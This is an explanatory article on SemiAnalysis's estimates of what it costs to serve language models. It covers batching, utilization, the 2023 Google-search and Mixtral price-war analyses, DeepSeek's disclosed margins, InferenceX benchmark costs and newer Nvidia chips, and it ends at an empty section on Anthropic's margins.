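# SemiAnalysis on the cost of serving language models and the race to cut prices

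## What it costs to serve a language model

SemiAnalysis is a research firm that covers the semiconductor and AI industries. Since 2023 it has published estimates of what companies spend to run language models for their users, and of who makes money at the prices they charge. Dylan Patel, its founder, chief executive and chief analyst, started it alone, and it has grown into a team since 2020, according to SemiAnalysis' *Dylan Patel*, a profile on its website. The firm publishes a partly free newsletter and an open benchmark of AI chips called InferenceX. It also sells consulting, custom research and industry models to investors and companies. SemiAnalysis' *Tokenomics Model* describes one of these models, an Excel workbook updated quarterly. The workbook counts the AI chips that each large buyer owns, calculates how much text those chips can produce, and compares the result with usage and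 revenue. Newsletter membership does not include it, and the sales team quotes the price on request. Some of the firm's reports are also partly paywalled. *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark*, by Chen, Patel and colleagues (2025), gives its speed measurements to everyone but reserves the detailed analysis of capital and operating costs for subscribers. Outsiders can therefore often redo the firm's arithmetic but cannot check every assumption behind it.

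### Reading the prompt, writing the reply

A language model handles text as tokens, which are often only parts of words, and providers measure and bill their service in tokens. Training sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces. Inference, or serving, uses the finished parameters to answer requests. A developer pays to train a model once, but inference costs grow with every request. Erdil (2025) writes in *Inference economics of language models*, a theoretical study from the research group Epoch, that total inference costs now rival the initial cost of training and sometimes exceed it.

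A language model answers a prompt in two stages. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and stores intermediate results for each token in a working memory called the KV cache, after the "keys" and "values" it holds. In decode, the model writes the reply one token at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip cannot generate them all at once and has to read the parameters and the KV cache from memory again for every new token. The fast storage on the processor is far too small to hold the parameters and the cache. Erdil gives the example of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion parameters. One of its 80 layers takes up about 1.75 gigabytes, while each chip has about 50 megabytes of such storage.

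These fetches usually determine how fast decode runs. Suppose a hypothetical chip reads 4 trillion bytes per second from memory and performs 800 trillion arithmetic operations per second. It runs a model with 10 billion parameters at two bytes each. Reading all 20 billion bytes takes 5 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token requires about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and takes 0.025 milliseconds. With a single user, the arithmetic units are busy 0.5% of the time and wait for data the rest.

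Arithmetic is the limit for prefill on the same chip, because a prompt of 1,000 tokens needs 25 milliseconds of arithmetic but still only one 5-millisecond read of the parameters. SemiAnalysis' *Memory bound vs compute bound* describes this split between prefill and decoding as usual in practice. Chen and colleagues encountered it when they tested the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 with short prompts and long replies. Nvidia's H100 chip produced less than half the output of competing chips, all of which had more memory, and the researchers attributed the gap to memory limits.

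### From chip-hours to tokens

Whether a provider rents its chips or owns them, it pays for them by the hour in effect, and the cost of a token depends on how many tokens an hour yields:

cost per million tokens = hourly chip cost × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second per chip × 3,600 × share of time in use)

A chip that costs $2 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens per second makes 3.6 million tokens in an hour if it runs constantly, at about $0.56 per million. If it is idle half the time, it makes 1.8 million tokens for the same $2, and the cost rises to $1.11 per million. The calculation in SemiAnalysis' *Cost per million tokens* leaves out idle time. That suits a benchmark, where the chip is always busy, but it gives a lower bound on the cost for a company whose traffic falls at night.

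The hourly cost is itself an estimate from a cost model. SemiAnalysis' *Total cost of ownership* lists what can go into it besides the chip: the host computer, networking, power, cooling, the building, financing, depreciation, maintenance and expected utilization. If an hourly cost already allows for idle time, the formula must omit its last term to avoid counting that time twice.

The cost also depends on whether a company buys or rents its chips. Chen and colleagues found that companies that bought their chips could sometimes produce tokens more cheaply on hardware from AMD, Nvidia's rival, but customers who rented for less than six months always did better with Nvidia. The chips performed the same whether bought or rented, but AMD rents stayed high because only a handful of firms offered its chips on such short terms, compared with over a hundred for Nvidia's.

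The cost per token also depends on whether the prompt is counted along with the reply, and both conventions are in use. If a job has a prompt of 8,000 tokens and a reply of 1,000, dividing the bill by all 9,000 gives a figure one-ninth as large as dividing it by the reply alone.

### Why providers serve many users at once

Once the chip has fetched a block of parameters, it can apply them to the latest token of fifty conversations almost as easily as to one, because the arithmetic units were idle anyway. Providers therefore process requests together, in a batch, and current serving software lets new requests join as old ones finish. For the simplest case, with one chip and short prompts, Erdil writes the time per token as the larger of two quantities:

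time per token = max(p × N ÷ B, 2 × N × b ÷ C)

N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the bytes the chip reads per second, C the operations it performs per second, and b the batch size. The first quantity is the reading time, which is the same for any batch size, and the second is the arithmetic time, which grows with the batch. They are equal at a critical batch size of p × C ÷ (2 × B), which is 200 for the imaginary chip. If that chip costs $2 an hour and is in constant use, it would perform as follows.

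| Requests in batch | Time per token | Speed for each user (tokens/s) | Output of the chip (tokens/s) | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 ms | 200 | 200 | $2.78 |
| 10 | 5 ms | 200 | 2,000 | $0.28 |
| 200 | 5 ms | 200 | 40,000 | $0.014 |
| 400 | 10 ms | 100 | 40,000 | $0.014 |

Up to 200 requests at once on a chip, each additional request lowers the cost per token without slowing replies. Beyond that, replies slow down and the cost per token stops falling, so the provider does better to send extra requests to another chip.

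Real systems gain less from batching, mainly because users share the parameters but not the KV cache. If each conversation on the imaginary chip needs 0.1 gigabytes of cache, a batch of 200 adds 20 gigabytes to every read and doubles the time per token. Each user's speed drops to 100 tokens per second, and the cost rises to 2.8 cents per million tokens. Longer conversations make this worse. In practice, larger batches lower the cost per token but slow each user's reply, even well below the critical size.

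A provider can regain some speed by splitting the model across several chips, so that each reads only its share of the parameters. The chips must then exchange partial results several times in every layer, and the resulting delay grows with the number of chips. In a simplified version of Erdil's model, Llama 3 70B on H100 chips reaches its top speed, 234 tokens per second for one user, at about 26 chips; adding more slows it down. That version also implies that running at top speed costs only three times as much per token as the cheapest setting, which Erdil considers unrealistic because it assumes unlimited network capacity. Traffic between chips grows in proportion to the batch, so fast service often requires a batch smaller than the critical size, which reduces the savings from batching.

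A chip's throughput is its total output across all users, and interactivity is the speed at which each user receives tokens. SemiAnalysis compares serving at high throughput to a bus and serving at high interactivity to a race car. In an August 2026 example from its *InferenceX Articles*, raising interactivity from roughly 25 to 260 tokens per second cut throughput from about 5,900 tokens per second per chip to 200. Users got replies ten times as fast, but each token took about thirty times as much chip time. If a chip costs $2 an hour, that raises the cost per million tokens from 9 cents to $2.78.

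The right balance between speed and price depends on the customer. A company that wants a million documents summarized by morning can accept slower, cheaper service, but someone talking to a voice assistant needs quick replies. SemiAnalysis' *Offline inference* calls a single price per million tokens "close to meaningless" without the speed that goes with it.

The cost also depends on the model's design. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so the arithmetic per token depends on the number of parameters in use, perhaps tens of billions out of a trillion. But all the sub-networks must still be held in memory, and a large batch will use nearly all of them at every step.

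### Two meanings of utilization

People often use "utilization" for two different measures. One is the "share of time in use" in the formula, meaning the share of a chip's paid hours during which it serves requests. The other is the share of the chip's peak arithmetic speed that goes into useful work. The imaginary chip with one user has 100% utilization by the first measure and 0.5% by the second.

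Only the first belongs in the formula as a separate term. The number of tokens per second already reflects the second, so multiplying by it again overstates the cost, possibly by a large factor. A low value for the second doesn't necessarily mean waste. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* describes low values as natural in decode, where memory is the bottleneck, and suggests the share of peak memory speed as a more accurate measure. SemiAnalysis' *GPU utilization* explains that the percentage displayed by ordinary monitoring software shows only that some program was running on the chip, not how much of the chip it used.

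Even the first sense is less simple than the formula suggests. A chip is seldom completely idle, even on a quiet night. It is more likely to be handling ten requests when it could handle 200, which, by the table above, makes each token twenty times as expensive even though the chip is "in use" every second. AI agents, which call a model repeatedly while they carry out a task, also leave gaps when they stop to run other software. For a real service, the safest figure is everything it paid for chips over a whole day or week divided by the number of tokens it delivered in that time, but few outsiders have that figure.

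### From cost to price

The costs described so far are what a provider spends on computing, while the price is what it charges. To make a profit, a provider must charge enough to cover research, training and staff as well, though it may sell below cost for a while to win customers. Its inference gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying for the computing that serves customers. A low price can therefore reflect low computing costs or a thin margin, and it is impossible to tell which from the price list alone.

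Most price lists set separate prices for new input, cached input and output tokens. New input passes through prefill, which keeps the arithmetic units busy even for a single user. The imaginary chip reads a prompt at 40,000 tokens per second, which costs 1.4 cents per million tokens. Output passes through decode, which matches that cost only with an ideal batch and no cache to read, so providers usually charge more for it. Cached input is prompt text that the provider has already processed and stored. When a new request opens with the same instructions, document or earlier conversation, the provider can load the stored KV cache and skip prefill for that part. In *Optimizing AI Inference Economics*, a conversation published by the data-storage company WEKA, a SemiAnalysis analyst said that the three prices reflect how much computing each kind of token requires.

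Some providers that discount cached input charge extra to create the stored copy. Infracost's *Cached Token Pricing* notes that a customer who rarely reuses the copy may pay more than they would without a cache.

For heavy users of agents, cached input can make up most of the bill. SemiAnalysis has collected recordings of real coding sessions in which the median prompt is 140,000 tokens long and a perfect cache could supply a median of 99.2% of the input. At assumed prices per million tokens of $1 for new input, $0.10 for cached input and $5 for output, a request like that with a 1,000-token reply would cost 2 cents. Its blended price, averaged over all input and output tokens, would be about $0.14 per million. Without a cache, the same request would cost 14.5 cents, or $1.03 per million.

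## The two analyses of 2023: AI search and the Mixtral price war

In 2023 outsiders knew almost none of these quantities for any commercial service, so SemiAnalysis made assumptions about the rest. In February it estimated what Google would pay to answer every search with a language model. In December it asked how eight companies could offer the same model at ever lower prices.

### What ChatGPT cost to run

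ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, was a little over two months old when Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption*, put its hardware bill at $694,444 a day. They called the estimate "tricky" because several inputs were unknown, and they listed what they had assumed:

- a model the size of OpenAI's earlier GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters
- 13 million users a day, each receiving 15 responses
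- 2,000 tokens per response
- Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100, at $1 an hour each
- hardware that sits idle half the time

On these assumptions OpenAI needed 28,936 chips, and each query cost it 0.36 cents.

The article gives no cost per token, but one can be calculated from its assumptions. Thirteen million users with 15 responses each make 195 million queries a day, or 390 billion tokens at 2,000 tokens per query. Dividing the daily bill by that number gives about $1.78 per million tokens. Each chip would average 156 tokens per second over the day, or 312 while it was working.

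Three weeks later OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which it described as the model inside ChatGPT, for $2 per million tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* said this was a tenth of the price of the company's existing GPT-3.5 models and attributed the reduction to a 90% cut in ChatGPT's costs since December. A cost estimate based on OpenAI's February price list would have started from $20, so $1.78 was good by comparison.

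The match is still weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI charged the same rate for prompts as for replies, whereas the $1.78 is the whole bill divided by the tokens in replies alone. If prompts were as long as replies, OpenAI would have collected $4 for every million tokens its model generated. It may also have sold at a loss or at a large profit. The comparison can't confirm the daily bill either, because the number of users and the length of the responses cancel out of the cost per token. With half as many users, the bill would have been about $347,000 a day, and the cost per million tokens would still have been $1.78.

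### A language model in every Google search

Patel and Ahmad then applied the figure of 0.36 cents per ChatGPT response to Google. Their sources told them that Google handled about 320,000 searches per second, or 10.1 trillion a year. Google's search business had revenue of $162.45 billion in 2022, or 1.61 cents per search. The division that includes Search had an operating margin of 34.15%, so they put the cost of a search at 1.06 cents, leaving a profit of 0.55 cents. Adding a ChatGPT response to every search would have used up about two-thirds of that profit and cost Google an extra $36 billion a year. Google would also have needed 4.1 million A100 chips, which would have cost more than $100 billion with servers and networking.

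They said that this was "never going to happen" and called it a "fun thought experiment" that assumed no improvement in software or hardware. Four days later, in *Peeling The Onion's Layers*, Patel and Ahmad (2023) published a much lower estimate. They looked at 84 real responses from Microsoft's new AI search and found that the answers averaged about 350 tokens, not 2,000. That change takes the bill from $36 billion to $6.3 billion. They also assumed that a fifth of searches, such as those for a particular website, would need no language model, which lowers it to about $5 billion. Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, were cheaper for it than Nvidia's, and using them brought the estimate down to $3 billion, which implies that the chips saved about 40%.

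SemiAnalysis's search count was probably too high as well. Google said in 2025 that it handled more than 5 trillion searches a year, a figure that Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Answers Over 5 Trillion Searches Per Year* (2025) traces to internal data from that January. Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year* also mentions an outside estimate of 5.9 trillion. SemiAnalysis's sources may have counted something broader than what Google calls a search. If Google's figure is right and volume did not shrink between 2022 and 2025, the sums change as follows.

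| | At 10.1 trillion searches | At 5 trillion searches |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per search | 1.61 cents | 3.25 cents |
| Profit per search | 0.55 cents | 1.11 cents |
| Yearly bill, ChatGPT response on every search | $36 billion | $18 billion |
| Yearly bill after the savings in the second article | $3 billion | $1.5 billion |

Each search would then have earned twice as much, and Google could have afforded a more expensive answer than the article suggested.

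Google later put language models into search with AI Overviews, summaries above the usual links, and AI Mode, which works more like a chatbot. The company describes their cost in relative terms. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported in its *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) that its core AI responses cost less since it had moved both features to its Gemini 3 models; Search Engine Journal put the reduction at more than 30%. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) told investors that AI Mode responses cost less than at any time since launch. Without a starting figure in dollars, nobody outside Google can compare these reductions with the 0.36 cents of 2023.

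Profits provide a rougher check. In the third quarter of 2026 Alphabet had operating income of $40.6 billion, $11.1 billion of it from cloud computing, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The rest of the company, where Search is the largest business, earned about $29.5 billion in those three months. Patel and Ahmad put the profit of Google's services division for all of 2022 at $55.5 billion. Because revenue also grew a lot over those years, we can't work out the cost of the AI answers from these figures, but the answers plainly did not eliminate the profits of search.

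Advertising has turned out to be the harder problem. In February 2023, Patel and Ahmad warned in passing that Google would struggle to place ads in a model's reply. Search revenue grew 17% in the second quarter of 2026 but only 12% in the third, which Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, blamed on "lower monetization" in AI Mode (Landymore 2026, *Google's Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly*). People also seem to be searching more, although Patel and Ahmad expected them to search somewhat less as answers improved. Xinhua quotes Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that searches grew faster that quarter than at any time in five years.

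### Eight prices for one model

By December 2023 several companies had models that rivaled GPT-3.5, including Mixtral, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from the startup Mistral. Any company could rent chips and serve Mixtral, and *Inference Race To The Bottom* (Patel and Nishball, 2023) describes new hosts announcing their prices every few hours. OpenAI charged $2 per million output tokens for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Mistral had to undercut that price to win customers, even though Mixtral was more expensive to run.

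The article's example is a pair of H100 chips that cost $1.95 an hour each, or $3.90 together. At Mistral's price of $1.96 per million output tokens, the pair has to produce just under 2 million output tokens an hour to cover that cost. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for each host, counting only revenue from output and assuming that the chips are always busy.

| Host | Price per million output tokens | Output needed to break even (tokens/s) |
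|---|---|---|
| Mistral | $1.96 | 550 |
| Fireworks | $1.60 | 680 |
| Together | $0.60 | 1,800 |
| Perplexity | $0.56 | 1,900 |
| Neets | $0.55 | 2,000 |
| Anyscale | $0.50 | 2,200 |
| DeepInfra | $0.27 | 4,000 |
| OpenRouter | free | none is enough |

Some hosts also charged for input, which lowers the bar. Mistral asked $0.65 per million input tokens and Fireworks $0.40, while Together charged nothing.

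Patel and Nishball thought most chat users need at least 40 to 50 tokens per second. At that speed, Mistral would have to serve 11 to 14 users at once on each pair of chips to break even, and DeepInfra 80 to 100. They wrote that even with chips loaded around the clock, Mistral "barely squeaks by", and that hosts could not make money at the lowest prices with older A100 chips either, though these were better value for Mixtral. They concluded that every host was losing money. They believed OpenAI had strong margins because its huge number of users let it run large batches.

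### Why batching helps Mixtral less

Each layer of Mixtral has eight sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through two of them. With a single user, the chip reads only those two, but with a large batch it reads nearly all eight.

If tokens spread evenly over the experts, the chance that one token skips a given expert is 6 in 8, or 0.75. The chance that all the tokens in a batch of B skip it is 0.75^B, so the expected share of experts that the chip must read is:

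share of experts read = 1 − 0.75^B

The table compares the result with a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. The last two columns show how much the chip reads per token produced, as a percentage of what it reads with one user.

| Requests in batch | Share of experts read | Reading per token, Mixtral's experts | Reading per token, dense model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 100% | 100% |
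| 4 | 68% | 68% | 25% |
| 8 | 90% | 45% | 12.5% |
| 16 | 99% | 25% | 6.3% |
| 64 | about 100% | 6.3% | 1.6% |

Batching eight requests cuts the reading per token by just over half in Mixtral and by seven-eighths in a dense model. A host serving Mixtral to few customers therefore gains little from batching. From about 16 requests on, the chip reads nearly every expert, so each doubling of the batch halves the reading per token in both designs. Mixtral's total saving stays at a quarter of the dense model's, but only because Mixtral reads just a quarter of its experts for a single request. It never reads more than a dense model with the same total number of parameters.

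Patel and Nishball gave this effect as a main reason why developers "can't just keep stacking on more and more experts forever". The arithmetic shows only that more experts require more traffic. In a batch of 64, each of Mixtral's eight experts handles 16 tokens on average. If a model had 64 experts and still used two per token, each would handle only two, and a host would need a batch of 512 to get back to 16. That is a serious obstacle for a small host but much less of one for a company with millions of users. Developers did keep adding experts, and large providers made them affordable by spreading them over many chips.

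### Testing a host from outside

Customers can't see a host's batch size, but they can measure how fast replies arrive. Patel and Nishball noticed that Mistral's service was fairly quick, which suggested small batches and therefore a high cost per token. They took this as a sign that Mistral was selling at a loss to attract customers.

SemiAnalysis examined Together more closely because it considered Together the best of the cheap hosts. It varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Together's service reached about 170 tokens per second at a temperature of 0 with a long, very predictable text, and about 80 at a temperature of 2 with difficult requests of similar length.

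They inferred that Together was using speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once. If the text is predictable, most guesses are right and the large model produces several tokens in one step, but it rejects most guesses if the text is random. Ordinary decoding does the same work per token at any temperature, so the drop is good evidence for speculative decoding. But the test changed both the temperature and the difficulty of the text, so it can't separate their effects, and other customers' traffic may also have varied.

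Speculative decoding also helps a mixture-of-experts model less, because the guessed tokens may go to different experts. For a single user, checking four tokens at once means reading about 68% of Mixtral's experts instead of 25%, if the tokens spread evenly. The method then saves reading only if at least three of the four tokens are usable.

### Was every host losing money?

Two months later the firm took a milder view. In *Groq Inference Tokenomics*, Patel and Nishball (2024) estimated that Mistral, Together and Fireworks were breaking even or making a slight profit, but they still believed that the other hosts were losing money or misleading customers about the model they served. Serving software may have improved since the earlier estimate, so the new one doesn't prove that it was wrong when it appeared.

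They also wrote that a host serving the unmodified model needed batches of at least 64 to make a profit. At 40 to 50 tokens per second for each user, a batch of 64 yields 2,560 to 3,200 tokens per second, so a million tokens cost 34 to 42 cents on the two H100s. Together's price of 60 cents covers that, but DeepInfra's 27 cents does not. If the chips are idle half the time, the cost doubles to 68 to 85 cents, and of the eight hosts only Mistral and Fireworks charged more than that for output. A host with a middling price could therefore make or lose money depending mostly on how busy it was, which SemiAnalysis could only guess.

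The cheapest hosts could also cut costs with quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits so the chip has less to read. Going from 16 bits to 8 could nearly double the output of a chip that spends most of its time reading parameters, and the 34 to 42 cents would fall to about 17 to 21 cents, below DeepInfra's price. In December Patel and Nishball had accused some of the cheap hosts of quantizing carelessly and reported that their models gave worse answers than the 16-bit original, so their lower prices came partly from lower quality.

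The same article predicted that researchers would get 8-bit serving to work without loss of quality, but that 4-bit serving in the INT4 format would fail for very large models. The second forecast was too pessimistic. Developers have since served much larger models than Mixtral at four bits, often after training them for that precision. This training is consistent with the article's warning that a host generally has to fine-tune a model after quantizing it.

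### Groq and the price of speed

Groq, a startup that designs its own AI chips, joined the price war at $0.27 per million tokens, with up to four times the speed of other services. Its chip has no external memory, only 230 megabytes on the processor itself. This avoids the slow reads that limit decode on other chips, but the capacity is tiny. Patel and Nishball counted 576 chips in the system that served Mixtral, with about 132 gigabytes in total, less than the 160 gigabytes on two H100s.

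Counting only the cost of chips and their parts, Patel and Nishball found Groq cheaper per token than an Nvidia system set up for fast replies to a few users. Compared with an Nvidia system set up for large batches, Groq produced about a tenth of the output per dollar. Yet it charged $0.27, the same as hosts that relied on large batches. Patel and Nishball suggested that Groq might be subsidizing the price to attract attention, and noted that it was raising money at the time.

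SemiAnalysis also explained why hosts with Nvidia chips had not responded with fast services of their own. Eight H100s could already give a Mixtral user about 280 tokens per second, and perhaps 420 with speculative decoding, but the hosts saw no market for faster replies at ten times the price. SemiAnalysis expected that to change once AI agents became popular, because an agent has to wait for each reply before it can continue.

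## Measured costs and the return of profit, 2024 to 2026

In March 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose open-weight model R1 had shaken stock markets that January, disclosed what it cost to run R1 and another model, V3, for 24 hours. SemiAnalysis had to guess such numbers for Mixtral. The total was $87,072, according to Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins*, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each Nvidia H800, a variant of the H100 with slower networking. That works out to 1,814 chips on average.

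DeepSeek also calculated what it would have earned if every customer had paid the full R1 price. The table reconstructs that figure from the traffic reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, and the prices in Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025).

| Type of token | Tokens in 24 hours | Price per million | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 342 billion | $0.14 | $48,000 |
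| New input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,000 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $368,000 |

The total matches DeepSeek's own revenue figure of $562,027. Subtracting the cost leaves $474,955, which is 84.5% of revenue and 545% of the cost. Many headlines used the 545% figure. Dividing the cost by output tokens alone gives 52 cents per million.

DeepSeek warned that its actual revenue was "substantially lower" than the theoretical figure because V3 was cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and customers got a discount at night. The company would still have covered its computing costs if it had collected about 16% of the theoretical revenue.

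The cost side is also favorable because DeepSeek moved chips to research and training at night, when demand fell, so the bill includes little idle time. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* gives an average of 226.75 machines with eight chips each and a peak of 278. A company with no other work for its chips would have to pay for all 278 machines all day, which would raise the bill by 23% to about $107,000.

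### Low cost and slow replies

Four months later Zhou, Kourabi and Patel (2025), in *DeepSeek Debrief*, argued that DeepSeek's low price came with worse service for its users. They compared hosts of R1 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. DeepSeek's own service kept users waiting many seconds for the first token and then delivered about 25 tokens per second. It also accepted only 64,000 tokens of context, one of the smallest limits among major providers. Microsoft charged 2.5 times as much but started replying 25 seconds sooner. Customers turned to other hosts, where use of DeepSeek's models grew nearly twentyfold after R1's release, while DeepSeek's own share of traffic to its models shrank every month.

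Zhou and colleagues concluded that DeepSeek was deliberately running very large batches to keep as many chips as possible for research. That fits SemiAnalysis' estimate in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, shared with the hedge fund High-Flyer. If that estimate is right, serving used less than 4% of those chips.

Outsiders soon came close to DeepSeek's efficiency. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a test of open-source software on 96 H100s, in which each eight-chip machine read 52,300 input tokens or wrote 22,300 output tokens per second. LMSYS put the cost at 20 cents per million output tokens. At that output speed, 20 cents corresponds to $16 an hour per machine, so the figure appears to leave out the separate machines that read the prompts. At the same hourly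 rate, new input costs about 8.5 cents per million tokens. DeepSeek's traffic contained 1.6 new input tokens for each output token, which brings the total to about 33 cents per million output tokens, compared with the 52 cents DeepSeek spent. Some gap is expected because a public service can't keep every machine full with prompts of one length, as a test can.

### How InferenceX measures cost

SemiAnalysis launched its InferenceX benchmark, originally called InferenceMAX, in October 2025. It reruns the tests as serving software changes, because new software arrives about weekly and new chips only about yearly. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that by February 2026 a full run used nearly 1,000 chips. The benchmark covered six Nvidia products, from the H100 to the GB300, and AMD's competing chips, all running open-weight models such as DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS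 120B. SemiAnalysis planned to add Google's and Amazon's own chips, which also serve large commercial models, but had not yet done so.

A typical test gives the model a prompt of 8,000 tokens and asks for a reply of 1,000. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* explains that the benchmark repeats this test with different numbers of simultaneous requests. Each run produces one measurement of throughput and one of interactivity, and the best runs form a curve. Combining this curve with the hourly cost of owning the chip gives a curve of cost per million tokens.

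The table shows three points for R1 in 8-bit precision, with prompts and replies of 1,000 tokens each. The costs come from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · 每美元性能*, the Chinese version of a page on performance per dollar. The page assumes $1.95 an hour for Nvidia's B200 and $1.30 for the older H100. The last two columns show the output of each chip, calculated from those costs.

| Speed for each user (tokens/s) | B200, cost per million | H100, cost per million | B200 output (tokens/s) | H100 output (tokens/s) |
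|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | $0.11 | $1.36 | 4,900 | 270 |
| 71 | $0.54 | $4.86 | 1,000 | 74 |
| 100 | $1.09 | $15.70 | 500 | 23 |

The B200 costs 50% more per hour, but its tokens are 9 to 14 times cheaper. Going from 42 to 100 tokens per second makes a B200 token ten times as expensive, so the choice of speed affects cost about as much as the choice of chip.

These are costs for a busy, well-tuned system. Nvidia provided hardware, and engineers from Nvidia and AMD helped tune the software, so an ordinary host may do worse. When prefill and decode run on separate chips, Patel and colleagues divide output throughput by the number of decode chips alone, so a cost per output token calculated that way omits the cost of prefill. At the speeds LMSYS measured, a job with 8,000 new input tokens and 1,000 output tokens needs more than three times as much machine time for prefill as for decode.

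The original test also provides little information about agents, whose prompts are long and mostly cached. SemiAnalysis has since added an agentic workload, and its *Agentic inference costs* reports results for newer models and chips.

### Fourteen times the output from the same chip

*AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, May 2026) showed how much software can change these curves. A B300 chip running R1 produced about 1,000 tokens per second with none of three techniques, about 8,000 with two of them, and about 14,000 with all three. The chip's hourly cost stays the same, so using all three cuts the cost per token by a factor of about 14.

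One of the first two techniques spreads a model's experts over many chips. Suppose a model has 256 experts in each layer and uses 8 for each token, and each chip contributes 64 requests. With 8 chips, each holds 32 experts, and each expert handles 16 tokens at a time. With 64 chips, each holds 4 experts, and each expert handles 128 tokens. Each chip does as much arithmetic as before but reads an eighth as many expert parameters. This is how large providers got around the limit that made Mixtral expensive for small hosts. The drawback is heavy traffic between chips, since every token has to be sent to its experts and back.

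The other puts prefill and decode on separate groups of chips. When one chip does both, each new prompt interrupts the replies in progress. Separate groups prevent these interruptions and let the provider choose the batch size and number of chips that suit each stage.

The third technique, multi-token prediction, raised the B300's figure from 8,000 to 14,000. It is a form of speculative decoding in which the large model makes its own guesses instead of using a small helper model. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) found in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* that it tends to hurt performance with very large batches, when the arithmetic units have no idle time left to use.

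The factor of 14 overstates what a leading provider gained in 2026, because the starting point uses none of the three techniques. DeepSeek was already spreading experts over many machines in early 2025, and Patel and colleagues say the big labs use the first two techniques in production. The techniques also don't always work well together. On AMD's MI355X, spreading experts and separating prefill worked reasonably in 8-bit precision, but adding 4-bit precision gave poor results.

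The biggest gains tend to come when a model or chip is new. After DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, throughput on the MI355X rose more than a hundredfold in 26 days, but it had started at an unusable 1 or 2 tokens per second for each user. On the B200, where the first version already worked, software raised output per megawatt by about 1.7 times in six weeks. When SemiAnalysis checked in February, performance on the H200, an older chip with mature software, had not changed in four months.

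A system can run fast and still produce wrong output. For over a week, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM software ran V4 with code written for a smaller model size. The software didn't crash, but by default it produced invalid text until SemiAnalysis contributed a fix.

### What newer chips add

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 connects 72 chips in one rack with fast links, so a provider can spread a model's experts across many chips without using the slower network between machines. Nishball and colleagues compared the best GB300 setup with the best H100 setup. Each GB300 chip had about 17 times the throughput of an H100 when both used 8-bit precision, and 32 times when the GB300 switched to 4-bit, which the H100 does not support natively. The switch to 4-bit accounts for nearly half of the 32-fold gain. Owning a GB300 costs about 1.7 times as much, so its tokens are roughly 10 times cheaper in 8-bit and 19 times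 cheaper in 4-bit.

Some published ratios are larger. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, claimed in 2024 that the chip generation that includes the B200 and GB300 would run inference up to 30 times as fast as the H100. Patel and colleagues measured a gap of up to 55 times between the H100 and the GB200, the GB300's predecessor, at 75 tokens per second for each user, and up to 100 times between an H100 in 8-bit precision and the GB300 in 4-bit. Ratios this high occur at speeds where the H100 can serve only a few users at once. A rack's advantage can also nearly disappear at higher speeds. At 60 tokens per second, each GB200 chip in a rack produced nearly three times as much as a B200, but at 130 it had almost no lead, because batches had become small enough for an ordinary eight-chip machine.

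By June 2026 the GB300 could serve DeepSeek V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, for 15.6 cents per million output tokens at 50 tokens per second per user. SemiAnalysis's assumptions had implied 34 to 42 cents at a similar speed for Mixtral, a model a small fraction of that size.

Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, should continue the trend. Nishball and colleagues expected it to more than double performance per watt, while the capital cost per watt rose only from $37.40 to $38.10. If so, the hardware cost per token would fall by about half. They made these forecasts before the system went on sale. Rents can also rise, as they had for one-year H100 contracts, which were up 40% since October 2025.

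### What a heavy user pays for Claude

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, charges far more than these costs. Its Opus 4.7 model had list prices of $5 per million input tokens, $0.50 per million cached input tokens, and $25 per million output tokens. When SemiAnalysis staff used Claude for programming, they sent about 300 input tokens for every output token, and at least 90% of the input came from the cache. If exactly 90% did, the average price is as follows.

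| Type of token | Tokens | Price per million | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 270 | $0.50 | 135 |
| New input | 30 | $5 | 150 |
| Output | 1 | $25 | 25 |
| All | 301 | $1.03 | 310 |

Nishball and colleagues estimated an average of $0.99, which corresponds to a cache rate of about 91%. Output has the highest list price but makes up only 8% of the bill. The cache rate has far more influence on the average, which would be $0.63 at a 99% rate and $5.07 with no cache. The calculation ignores the extra charge for storing text in the cache. If storing cost 25% more than ordinary input, the average would be $1.15.

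The $0.99 average reflects SemiAnalysis's unusually heavy use of agents. Its spending on Claude has reached an annual rate of $10.95 million. Someone who asks short questions pays a much higher average price per token.

### Anthropic's margins

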